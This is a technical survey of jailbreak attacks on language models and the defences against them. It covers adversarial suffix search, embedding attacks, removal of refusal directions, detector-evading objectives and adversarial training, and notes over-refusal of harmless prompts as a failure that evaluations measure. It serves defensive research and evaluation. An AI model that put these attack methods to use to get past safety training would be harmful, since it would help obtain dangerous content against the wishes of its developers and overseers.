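# Embedding-space regularisation and activation steering as defences against jailbreaks

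## Suffix attacks, embeddings and the ways to constrain them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for weapon-building instructions. To get around this training, an attacker can add an adversarial suffix after the request. The suffix is a string that is usually meaningless to a human reader. Attackers usually find such strings with a search program guided by the model's output probabilities.

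Many defences against suffixes work on the text, for example by filtering odd-looking prompts or having a second model judge the prompt. Others work on the numbers that the model computes from the text. Embedding-space regularisation is any penalty or limit on those numbers, and activation steering adds, removes or limits one chosen direction in them while the model runs. These defences are attractive because suffixes vary widely in wording but may vary much less in what they do inside the model.

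### From text to activations

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) write these embeddings as the columns of a matrix $W^E$, where column $v$ is the embedding of token $v$.

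The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the process for the vector $x_i^{(l)}$ at token position $i$ and layer $l$. It starts as the embedding, $x_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i)$, and each layer adds two things to it:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

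The attention term brings in information from positions 1 to $i$, and the MLP term (a small neural network) transforms the result at position $i$ alone. The vector at an inner layer is called the activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

The subscript $1{:}i$ indicates that the activations at position $i$ depend only on the tokens up to and including $i$. A suffix therefore can't change the activations at the tokens of the harmful request, which come before it. It can change only those at its own positions and later ones, including the few formatting tokens that a chat program puts between the user's text and the model's reply. Arditi and colleagues looked at these formatting tokens for signs of how the model was about to respond.

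### The suffix attack as an optimisation problem

Up to 2023, most jailbreaks were products of human ingenuity, and attempts to find them automatically had met with limited success. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, changed that by treating the suffix as the unknown in an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the harmful request, $s$ the suffix, $y$ a target answer, and $\oplus$ the operation of joining two strings. The model gives the answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens one after another:

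$$p(y \mid x \oplus s) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} p(y_i \mid x \oplus s \oplus y_{1:i-1}).$$

The attacker looks for the suffix that makes this probability as large as possible. Researchers usually write that as minimising its negative logarithm, over all strings of $m$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{V}^m} \; -\log p(y \mid x \oplus s).$$

If the target answer has probability 0.01, the quantity is about 4.6. At probability 0.5 it is about 0.7.

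Zou and colleagues used as the target $y$ only an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, rather than a full harmful answer. They had no reason to insist on one answer when many would be acceptable, and they wanted suffixes that work across many requests. They relied on a model's tendency to continue with the answer once it has begun by agreeing. The attacker therefore optimises the first few words as a stand-in for the rest, and a suffix can make the opening likely without producing the harmful answer.

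Their method elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model. Suffixes they optimised on open models also worked on commercial models they could only query, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2, and 2.1% on Claude. These models are long out of date, but Fu and Wang still state the problem in nearly the same form.

### Token attacks and embedding attacks

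The minimisation above is hard because the attacker has to pick real tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a ten-token suffix has about $10^{47}$ candidates, and the attacker cannot move smoothly from one to the next. An attack under this restriction is a token attack. *MixAT* (2025) treats attacks that rephrase the whole request in ordinary language as a separate family, but they share the restriction because they also have to produce text.

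In an embedding attack, the attacker skips the token lookup and sets the input vectors directly, so they no longer have to be columns of $W^E$ and can lie anywhere in the space. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) defines a limited version, in which each token's embedding may move by a vector $\delta_i$ of length at most $\epsilon$. Because the space is continuous, the attacker can use gradients (the slopes of the loss) to find improvements directly, which is far faster than searching over discrete tokens.

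Only some people can do this. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, point out that commercial interfaces usually take text, and that an embedding perturbation made for one model does not carry over to another, because each model has its own embedding space. An embedding attacker therefore needs a model that he runs himself, which in practice means one with published weights. Given that, the attack is very strong: without any limit on how far the vectors could move, Schwinn and colleagues got Llama-2-7B-chat to begin an affirmative response to every request in their test set. The text-only interface is also a setting and not a law of nature. The documentation of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, describes an option that lets clients send embeddings over the network, with the warning "Only enable this flag for trusted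 users!" (The stated worry is that malformed input may crash the server, not jailbreaks.)

Defenders are interested in embedding attacks because they take little enough compute to simulate during training. An embedding attacker with no limits can do everything a token attacker can, since real tokens are points in the same space. This is no longer guaranteed when perturbations are limited to a radius $\epsilon$, because another token's embedding may lie outside the permitted ball, and a suffix adds positions that the original request didn't have. It is therefore unclear whether training against bounded embedding attacks should help against token attacks.

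### The refusal direction

Activation steering needs a direction to steer along. For refusal, the usual choice comes from a simple comparison. Arditi and colleagues ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and position, and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

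Here $\hat{r}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction, so they kept the one that did best on a further 32 instructions of each kind: removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and other behaviour had to change little. "The" refusal direction of a model is therefore one of many candidates, chosen for its effect, which they report in 13 open chat models.

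Three operations use it. For an activation $h$:

- The projection $\hat{r}^\top h$ measures how much of the direction the activation contains. Dividing by the length of $h$ gives the cosine similarity, which ignores how long the activation is.
- Addition, $h' = h + \alpha \hat{r}$, pushes the activation along the direction with strength $\alpha$.
- Removal, $h' = h - (\hat{r}^\top h)\,\hat{r}$, subtracts the projection and leaves everything at right angles to the direction as it was.

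Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and that harmful requests average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). If a new request produces the activation (2, 1), its projection onto this direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and its cosine similarity is 2/√5, or about 0.89. Removing the component along the direction gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. Adding the full difference to the original activation gives (5, 5), whose projection is 7. A defender who wants a projection of at least 4 could instead add 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.2, 2.6).

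The example also shows a weakness of removal. The average harmless request in it has a projection of 1.4, so removal, which sets the projection to 0, leaves an activation below ordinary harmless text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out more generally that removal is not guaranteed to leave an activation anywhere meaningful, and reports that it produced nonsense in one model.

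Researchers differ in which prompts they compare to find the refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts prompts that call for non-compliance with benign ones, which is close to the original comparison. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't. A harmless question that the model wrongly refuses counts as benign in the first comparison but as refused in the second, so the two directions may differ. The token position used for measurement also varies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but a token four places earlier in Llama-3.1-8B. A defence tuned to one such choice may not transfer to another model without recalibration.

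### Where a defender can act

A defender can change the model during training. One method is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to make it fail. The limit $\epsilon$ then applies to the simulated attacker, in the hope that the model learns to behave well everywhere inside the ball. Another method adds a penalty on the model itself, so that training minimises $L + \lambda R$, where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $R$ measures some unwanted property of the embeddings or activations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Fu and Wang combine the two methods. Their $R$ is the variance of the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measures how unevenly the matrix stretches space in different directions.

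A defender can also steer activations while the model runs, without changing its weights, typically by adding the refusal direction or keeping the projection onto it above a floor. This offers little protection against someone who runs the model on their own machine, because they can skip the steering step. Arditi and colleagues make the same point about safety instructions in a system prompt, the hidden text that a provider places before the conversation.

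The defender can also read the computation without changing it. A detector computes a score from the activations, such as their cosine similarity with the refusal direction, and blocks the request if the score falls in a suspicious range. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) survey defences by where they intervene, and object that most detectors of this type reduce the whole layer-by-layer computation to a single decision point.

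Attackers can use the same mathematics as defenders. They can add a penalty term to their search, as *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) does in embedding space. They can also include a detector's score in the objective, as Derya and Sunar did, so that the search favours suffixes the detector does not flag.

### What the tests measure

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate can vary greatly with two choices about how it is measured.

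The first is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. The crudest judge looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without them as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks on three open models with several judges. Translating requests into little-used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching and 2.7% of the time when a language model applied a rubric for specific and convincing answers. In a sample of 50 answers from one model, 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation. If the true rate is $\alpha$ (not the steering strength above), and the judge flags a share TPR of the harmful answers and a share FPR of the others,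 the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but its mix of false positives and false negatives differs, so the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This is a practical concern for steering, which can garble a model's output, because phrase matching will count garbled text as a successful attack.

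The other choice is the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues count a request as broken if any of up to $K$ answers passes the judge. With an independent chance $p$ per attempt, that happens with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so a chance of 1% grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison, 0.89 for one jailbreak method against 0.31 for another, in which the first method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the second had one. A defence can look good for the same reason, if its testers asked each question once. There is also the matter of what the model does with no attack at all, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reads its success rates next to the rate of unsafe answers to the unmodified requests. (It counts individual answers, not requests, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.)

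A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question that contains the word "kill". *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) defines over-refusal as the probability of refusal given a benign prompt, and the opposite failure as the probability of unsafe content given a toxic one. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports a defence that raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 53% to 99%.

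### What the attacker has and knows

A success rate also depends on the attacker's level of access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels, which correspond to the attacks above as follows.

| Access | What the attacker can see | What he can mount |
|---|---|---|
| White box | Weights, activations, gradients | Embedding attacks, token attacks with gradients, removal of the refusal direction |
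| Black box with scores | Output probabilities | Token attacks that use the probabilities as feedback |
| Black box, text only | The reply | Token attacks by trial and error, or with suffixes from another model |

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is a separate matter from their access. A fixed attack ignores the defence under test; testers often reuse a list of old jailbreak prompts or run a standard search without modification. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, based on how it works. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks can support a claim of robustness, following the old principle from cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows the system. They also give the attacker a large computing budget, since a defence that can be broken in a day on rented hardware isn't secure in any useful sense.

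Researchers have opposing expectations of constraints on embeddings and activations. Fu and Wang expect them to make the model more robust, because in their simplified setting the upper bound on a model's error under attack falls as the radius used in training grows. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences of various kinds with adaptive attacks and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Anyone who generalises from these results will expect a constraint to stop the attacks its designers anticipated but reveal the model's weak points to other attackers. Whether a constraint works depends largely on whether a suffix can produce a harmful answer without disturbing the constrained quantity.

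## What studies of model internals show about suffixes

Researchers compare a prompt's activations with and without a jailbreak to find out whether suffixes must disturb particular activations to work. They also change activations directly to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Both methods require access to the model's weights, so nearly all of the evidence comes from small open models.

### One refusal direction or several

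Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the activations governs refusal in each of the 13 chat models they studied, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters. Adding this direction to a model's activations made it refuse even a request to list the benefits of yoga. When they appended an adversarial suffix to harmful requests, the activations at the end of the prompt contained about as little of the refusal direction as those of harmless requests. A random suffix of the same length left the direction strongly present.

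If suffixes generally work this way, a defender has one well-defined quantity to protect. However, the analysis covers only one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The method also keeps only the best candidate direction for each model, so it can show that removing one direction is enough to switch off refusal, but it can't rule out others.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other refusal directions using gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Their loss was based on what a refusal direction should do. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones alone. Removing a direction found this way breaks refusal about as well as removing the standard one, but the drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA,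 a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, is 40% smaller on average. The standard direction therefore seems to carry some information unrelated to refusal.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Take $N$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The cone they span is the set of all combinations with non-negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

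With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, for instance, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane, which contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The search looks for cones in which every direction controls refusal. To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and removed each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The count of five is approximate, because the weakest directions in a cone get weaker as dimensions are added, and do so faster in smaller models.

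A cone does not by itself refute the single-direction account. Suppose that only the direction (0.71, 0.71) matters and that a harmful request has a projection of 5 on it. Removing either $b_1$ or $b_2$ then cuts the projection to 2.5, which might be enough to stop a refusal. Both would therefore look like refusal directions, although each is only part of the real one. Finding a second direction at right angles to the standard one doesn't refute the account either, because the two may not act independently. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed such a direction, the standard direction also became weaker in later layers.

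They therefore imposed a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing one direction leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They still found several such directions that break refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, which exceeded the rate for the standard direction once four or more were removed. Removing several standard directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, at least in that model.

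Removing a direction requires control over the running model, and an attacker who can only type text might not be able to affect these other directions at all. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes both to elicit an affirmative answer and to weaken the first independent direction. The suffixes did weaken that direction, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction outright. The reported measurement covers only the independent direction, but whether the standard direction stayed intact under these suffixes matters just as much for a defence.

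Later work also finds several directions, but mostly for different kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, including unsafe requests, incomplete requests and over-refusal. In one comparison, though, any two categories shared 76% to 96% of the internal features most closely tied to refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates refusals for lack of knowledge from refusals for safety. Adding the direction for either kind generally made models refuse prompts they had accepted. The effect was large in its Llama model, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma. An informal forum post, *Exploring the multi dimensional refusal subspace*, reports that removing one direction no longer disables refusal in some newer models, but removing several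 does.

Arditi and colleagues were right that removing one direction can be enough to break refusal, but the later studies show that it isn't the only such direction. If removing any one of several directions can produce a harmful answer, a defence that protects only one leaves the model vulnerable to attacks on the others.

### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

Suffixes are only one kind of jailbreak, and a constraint would be more useful if it also stopped others, such as role-play prompts and rewritten requests. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, argue that a common mechanism exists. They collected 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, two of which were suffixes found with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search method of Zou and colleagues). For each type that worked, they compared the activations at the end of the request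 with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference over 282 pairs. They call this average shift a jailbreak vector.

The vectors for different types of jailbreak were similar, with mean cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. Vectors for happiness, an unrelated concept, and for translation into Italian, which had failed as a jailbreak, were much less similar to them. A vector built from one type of jailbreak also worked against other types. Ball and colleagues selected jailbreaks that had succeeded, so the success rate started at 100%, and subtracted a vector from the model's activations as it ran. Every jailbreak vector brought the average rate below 18% in every model. The vector built from GCG suffixes brought it to 0% in all three models where they tried it, even though the suffixes were gibberish and the other jailbreaks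 were readable text.

One objection is that any strong push towards refusal would stop a jailbreak, whatever its mechanism. In most of the models, the jailbreak vectors point away from a harmfulness direction, which Ball and colleagues built much like the refusal direction. Subtracting a jailbreak vector therefore adds back some of that direction. To measure this contribution, they removed the harmfulness component from each vector and repeated the test. The table gives the average attack success rates, with a random vector of the same length for comparison.

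| Model | Jailbreak vector | Same vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

(The middle figures for the last two models agree to two decimals, as do their standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error.)

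Random vectors stopped between 15% and 43% of the jailbreaks, presumably by disturbing the model, so the baseline jailbreak success rate is well below 100%. Relative to that baseline, removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors eliminated between about 40% and 73% of their effect in six of the models, and almost none of it in MPT 7B. Even without that component, the jailbreak vectors stopped more jailbreaks than random vectors did in every model. Suppressing the model's representation of a request as harmful therefore seems to be a large part, but not all, of what these jailbreaks share in most models.

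The tests used jailbreaks collected beforehand, so they can't show what an attacker would do against a model already running with such a vector. Subtracting the vectors also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models, and 16 in Qwen, where the vectors had stopped almost all the jailbreaks.

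In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts, which makes 10,500 attempts, but they report 10,800. The other 300 may be the unmodified prompts. On five open models, they trained probes (small classifiers that read activations) to predict from the last token of a prompt whether the attempt would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

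The probes' accuracy on attack types seen in training was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing, which can happen only if some features associated with success in the training attacks are associated with failure in the new one. Probes transferred fairly well only in a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. The poor transfer in the other models is a concern for detectors trained on lists of known attacks.

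They also used the probes to steer, and non-linear probes gave larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. This suggests that a single direction misses part of what makes a jailbreak work. They report that defensive steering did about as well as safety fine-tuning, but they tested it on 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, so the result is weak evidence about suffixes. They also chose attack methods meant to work on any model, which would exclude suffixes optimised on the model under attack.

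These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. Ball and colleagues test whether a correction learned from one type of jailbreak stops another. Kirch and colleagues test whether the features that separate successful attempts from failed ones are the same across types. Suppose that every attempt, successful or not, lowers the projection onto the refusal direction from 5 to about 2. Adding 3 back might then stop every successful attempt. But a probe trained to tell successes from failures would get no useful information from the projection, and would have to rely on peculiarities of the attacks in its training set. Ball and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that lowered harmfulness the most weren't the ones that succeeded most often, which is compatible with this explanation. Jailbreaks may therefore share a shift that doesn't determine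 which of them work.

This is a guess. Neither study tested it, and although they used several of the same attacks, they had only one model in common. If it is right, defences that push activations back towards refusal should carry over to new attacks better than classifiers trained to recognise successful ones. Both groups also claim more than they measured. Kirch and colleagues say that jailbreaks have "distinct, non-overlapping" features, but poor transfer of probes doesn't show this. A correction that works across types of jailbreak also doesn't show that they all break the model in the same way.

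### Suffixes aimed at the refusal direction

The studies so far mostly measure what happens to the refusal direction when an attack succeeds, but an attacker can also target the direction itself. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (October 2025) did this with *RAID* (Refusal-Aware and Integrated Decoding), an attack that requires full access to the model and produces a separate suffix for each request. They claim in their abstract that embedding-space regularisation matters for "understanding and mitigating LLM jailbreak vulnerabilities".

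Its objective has three parts. The first is the usual term, which makes a harmful answer more likely. The second is a penalty, guided by the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, that keeps the activations away from those the model produces when it refuses. The third favours suffixes that resemble ordinary text, since filters can catch gibberish. The regulariser in this study is therefore part of the attack, and the target model is unchanged.

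Nguyen, Le and colleagues tested RAID on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, against four earlier methods: PEZ, GCG, COLD-Attack and ASETF. They ran it on four open models without a system prompt and then on Llama-2-7B with two different ones. The shorter system prompt is one sentence asking the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, and the longer one also asks for safe and unbiased answers. These are the attack success rates on Llama-2-7B:

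| Attack | No system prompt | Short system prompt | Long system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 18.00% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 88.00% | 20% | 0% |
| COLD-Attack | 88.85% | 50% | 20% |
| ASETF | 91.00% | not available | not available |
| RAID | 92.35% | 60% | 20% |

RAID succeeded every time on Mistral-7B, Guanaco-7B and Vicuna-7B. It was also faster than GCG, averaging 93 seconds per request against 1,146. These models all date from 2023. The paper defines success as an answer that violates safety guidelines or gives harmful instructions, but it does not identify the judge.

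It is unclear how much the refusal penalty contributed. RAID beats ASETF by 1.35 percentage points, but the ASETF figure comes from that method's own paper, not from a run under the same conditions. COLD-Attack, which has no refusal penalty, ties with RAID under the longer system prompt. Both experiments compare whole attack methods and neither removes only the penalty, so the gain could come from the penalty, the text-like suffixes, or the way the method turns vectors back into tokens. The study also lists as a finding that refusals form dense clusters in embedding space, but its experiments measured success rates and running times, not clustering.

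The drop under system prompts is more striking than the differences between attacks. One polite sentence that did not mention refusal cut RAID's success rate from 92% to 60% and GCG's from 88% to 20%. I would not rely on the exact sizes of these drops, because every figure under a system prompt is a multiple of ten, which suggests a small sample. The plain text instruction apparently weakened these attacks, but the study tested no other defence to compare it with. Nguyen, Le and colleagues leave to future work whether a refusal-aware penalty could strengthen defensive training, so the claim about mitigation is a conjecture.

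Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, dropped the harmful answer from the objective altogether and optimised suffixes only to suppress the refusal direction. They varied where the suppression applies, hoping to learn where the model represents refusal. One version targets a single layer and token position, others target every position in one layer or one position across all layers, and the broadest targets every layer and position. They reason that if the broadest version works best, refusal is probably spread across the model.

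They tested one suffix per version on Llama-2-7B-chat, with three judges. Judged by phrase matching, the broadest version succeeded 91% of the time, the single-site version 84%, and ordinary GCG 76%. They conclude that refusal is distributed, but concede that a broader target may simply make the search more effective.

The other judges do not support this ranking. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, put the broadest version at 9% and the single-site version at 6%, while the HarmBench classifier put them at 1% and 4%, reversing the order. Phrase matching also counted 39% of the answers as successes when there was no suffix, while both classifiers counted none. *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, an abstract on the ICLR website, appears to describe the same work but concludes the opposite, that suppression at a single site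 works better and refusal is localised. I would treat the question of location as open.

Cakar and colleagues don't stress their more useful result, which is that removing the refusal direction directly from the activations produced harmful answers far more often than suffixes optimised to suppress it. Direct removal produced them 54% of the time according to LlamaGuard and 62% according to HarmBench, compared with at most 9% for the suffixes. The suffixes removed the stock phrases of refusal but mostly didn't produce a harmful answer, so the absence of those phrases isn't enough to show that a jailbreak worked. Perhaps the suffixes suppressed the direction only partly, or perhaps they disturbed the model so much that it no longer addressed the request.

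They also ran a faster version of the ordinary suffix search on four Gemma 3 models. The success rate, judged by phrase matching, fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. The smallest model, at 270 million, scored 100% but had become incoherent. They suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way, but they didn't measure representations, and stronger safety training or too short a search would explain the trend equally well.

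### Why influence on refusal is not enough for a defence

When removing a direction makes refusals disappear, this shows that the model needed it to refuse those requests. When adding it makes refusals appear, this shows that the direction can cause refusal. A correlation between suffixes and low projections couldn't establish either point.

A defence needs something else. Let $A$ be the set of suffixes that obtain a harmful answer, and let $G$ be the set of suffixes that leave the projection onto the refusal direction above some floor. A defender who blocks every prompt that falls below the floor is safe only if no suffix belongs to both sets:

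$$A \cap G = \varnothing.$$

RAID can't test this condition. Its penalty drives the search towards low projections and away from $G$, so its successes show at most that $A$ has members outside $G$. More successes of the same kind wouldn't show whether $A$ also has members inside $G$. Nor does the suffix that Arditi and colleagues analysed, which they found by an ordinary search and which happened to lower the projection. An attacker facing a floor on the projection has a reason to search inside $G$ instead.

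The independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues are the best evidence that an attacker would find a suffix that works without lowering the projection onto the standard refusal direction. They are constructed so that removing one barely changes that projection, yet the model then answers some harmful requests. This is an intervention on activations and not a suffix, but it shows that high projections and harmful answers can occur together. A defender could guard several directions at once, but it would be hard to know how many are enough, since Wollschläger and colleagues say they can't rule out further regions that control refusal.

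A steering defence that restores the projection also changes how the model responds, which changes $A$. Training methods that remove the refusal direction so that the model learns to refuse without it have the same effect. In either case, old suffixes may stop working and new ones may start to, and studies of the original model can't show how many.

Running RAID with its penalty reversed would help test whether guarding the direction is enough. The search would look for suffixes that obtain harmful answers from the defended model while keeping the projection as high as it is for an ordinary refused request. If a well-funded search kept failing, that would be evidence that guarding the direction is enough.

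## Why training on perturbed embeddings should help against token attacks

A defender who guards refusal directions has to know which ones an attacker will use. Adversarial training doesn't require this knowledge, because the model learns from whatever altered inputs make it comply. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, where finding the worst small change to the pixels is quick. Searching over real tokens is much slower, which is a problem because training needs new attacks throughout.

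R2D2, an adversarial training method from 2024, runs GCG during training, which takes 2,570 passes through the network per attack. Later that year, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues proposed CAT (continuous adversarial training) in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. CAT searches for attacks in embedding space, which takes 20 passes per attack. A training step took about three seconds with CAT and 26 minutes with R2D2, although R2D2's batch was four times as large.

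### How the training works

Each safety example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y$ and a refusal $\tilde{y}$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The request's sequence of embeddings is $e(x)$, and the model's weights are $\theta$. Training alternates between two steps.

The first step is the inner search, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the change to the embeddings that makes the harmful answer most likely:

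$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_1\rVert,\dots,\lVert\delta_{|x|}\rVert \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta\big(y \mid e(x)+\delta\big).$$

The search starts with every $\delta_i$ at zero. At each of ten steps, it moves each $\delta_i$ a short way in a direction that raises the probability of the harmful answer, then shortens any $\delta_i$ longer than $\epsilon$.

The second step is the outer update, which holds $\delta^*$ fixed and adjusts the weights. Fu and Wang write the whole objective as

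$$\min_\theta \Big\{ -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\tilde y)} \log \frac{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y \mid e(x)+\delta^*)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,a)} \log p_\theta(a \mid u) \Big\}.$$

The first average is over the safety examples, weighted by $\alpha$. If the refusal has probability 0.1 under the perturbation and the harmful answer has probability 0.2, the ratio of refusal to harmful answer is 0.5, and its negative logarithm is about 0.7. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.01, the ratio rises to 50 and the negative logarithm falls to about −3.9.

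The second average runs over ordinary requests $u$ with good answers $a$, and preserves the model's usefulness. Without it, a model could do well by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. They still had to limit the first term, because the loss can fall without limit as the probability of the harmful answer approaches zero, and models that went too far in this direction stopped answering harmless requests. Training therefore almost stops raising the probability of the refusal once it is above about 61%, and almost stops lowering the probability of the harmful answer once it is below about 0.7%.

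They also proposed a variant, CAPO, that needs no ordinary examples. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and aims for a fixed increase in the ratio of the probability of a refusal to that of a harmful answer, by a factor of about 7 in their usual setting. The loss penalises overshooting this target as much as undershooting it, so training does not keep pushing the model towards refusal once it reaches the target.

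### The original results

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench and scored the responses with the HarmBench classifier. CAT reduced the success rate of GCG from 70% to 5% on Gemma 2B, from 42.5% to 5% on Llama 2 7B, and from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral 7B. Training never used a suffix, so the robustness transferred from embedding attacks to token attacks.

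CAT's protection didn't extend to every token attack. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request in light of the target's replies. With CAT, PAIR's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral 7B and stayed at 40% on Phi-3-mini. CAPO reduced it to zero on Phi-3-mini, so the failure there may be due to CAT's loss rather than to embedding perturbations in general. These rates are based on 40 requests, so one request changes them by 2.5 points, and small differences mean little.

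In the most informative experiment, a control, Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO fine-tuning without the perturbations. GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by the same amount on Phi-3-mini. Learning to prefer refusals on unaltered requests wasn't enough, so CAPO's gain in robustness must have come from the inner search for perturbations.

They also tested trained Gemma models against embedding attacks and GCG, and found a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to the two. They conclude that embedding attacks can reliably replace token attacks in training. The reported p-value of 0.0075 matches this correlation with four data points, so the result probably rests on four versions of one small model.

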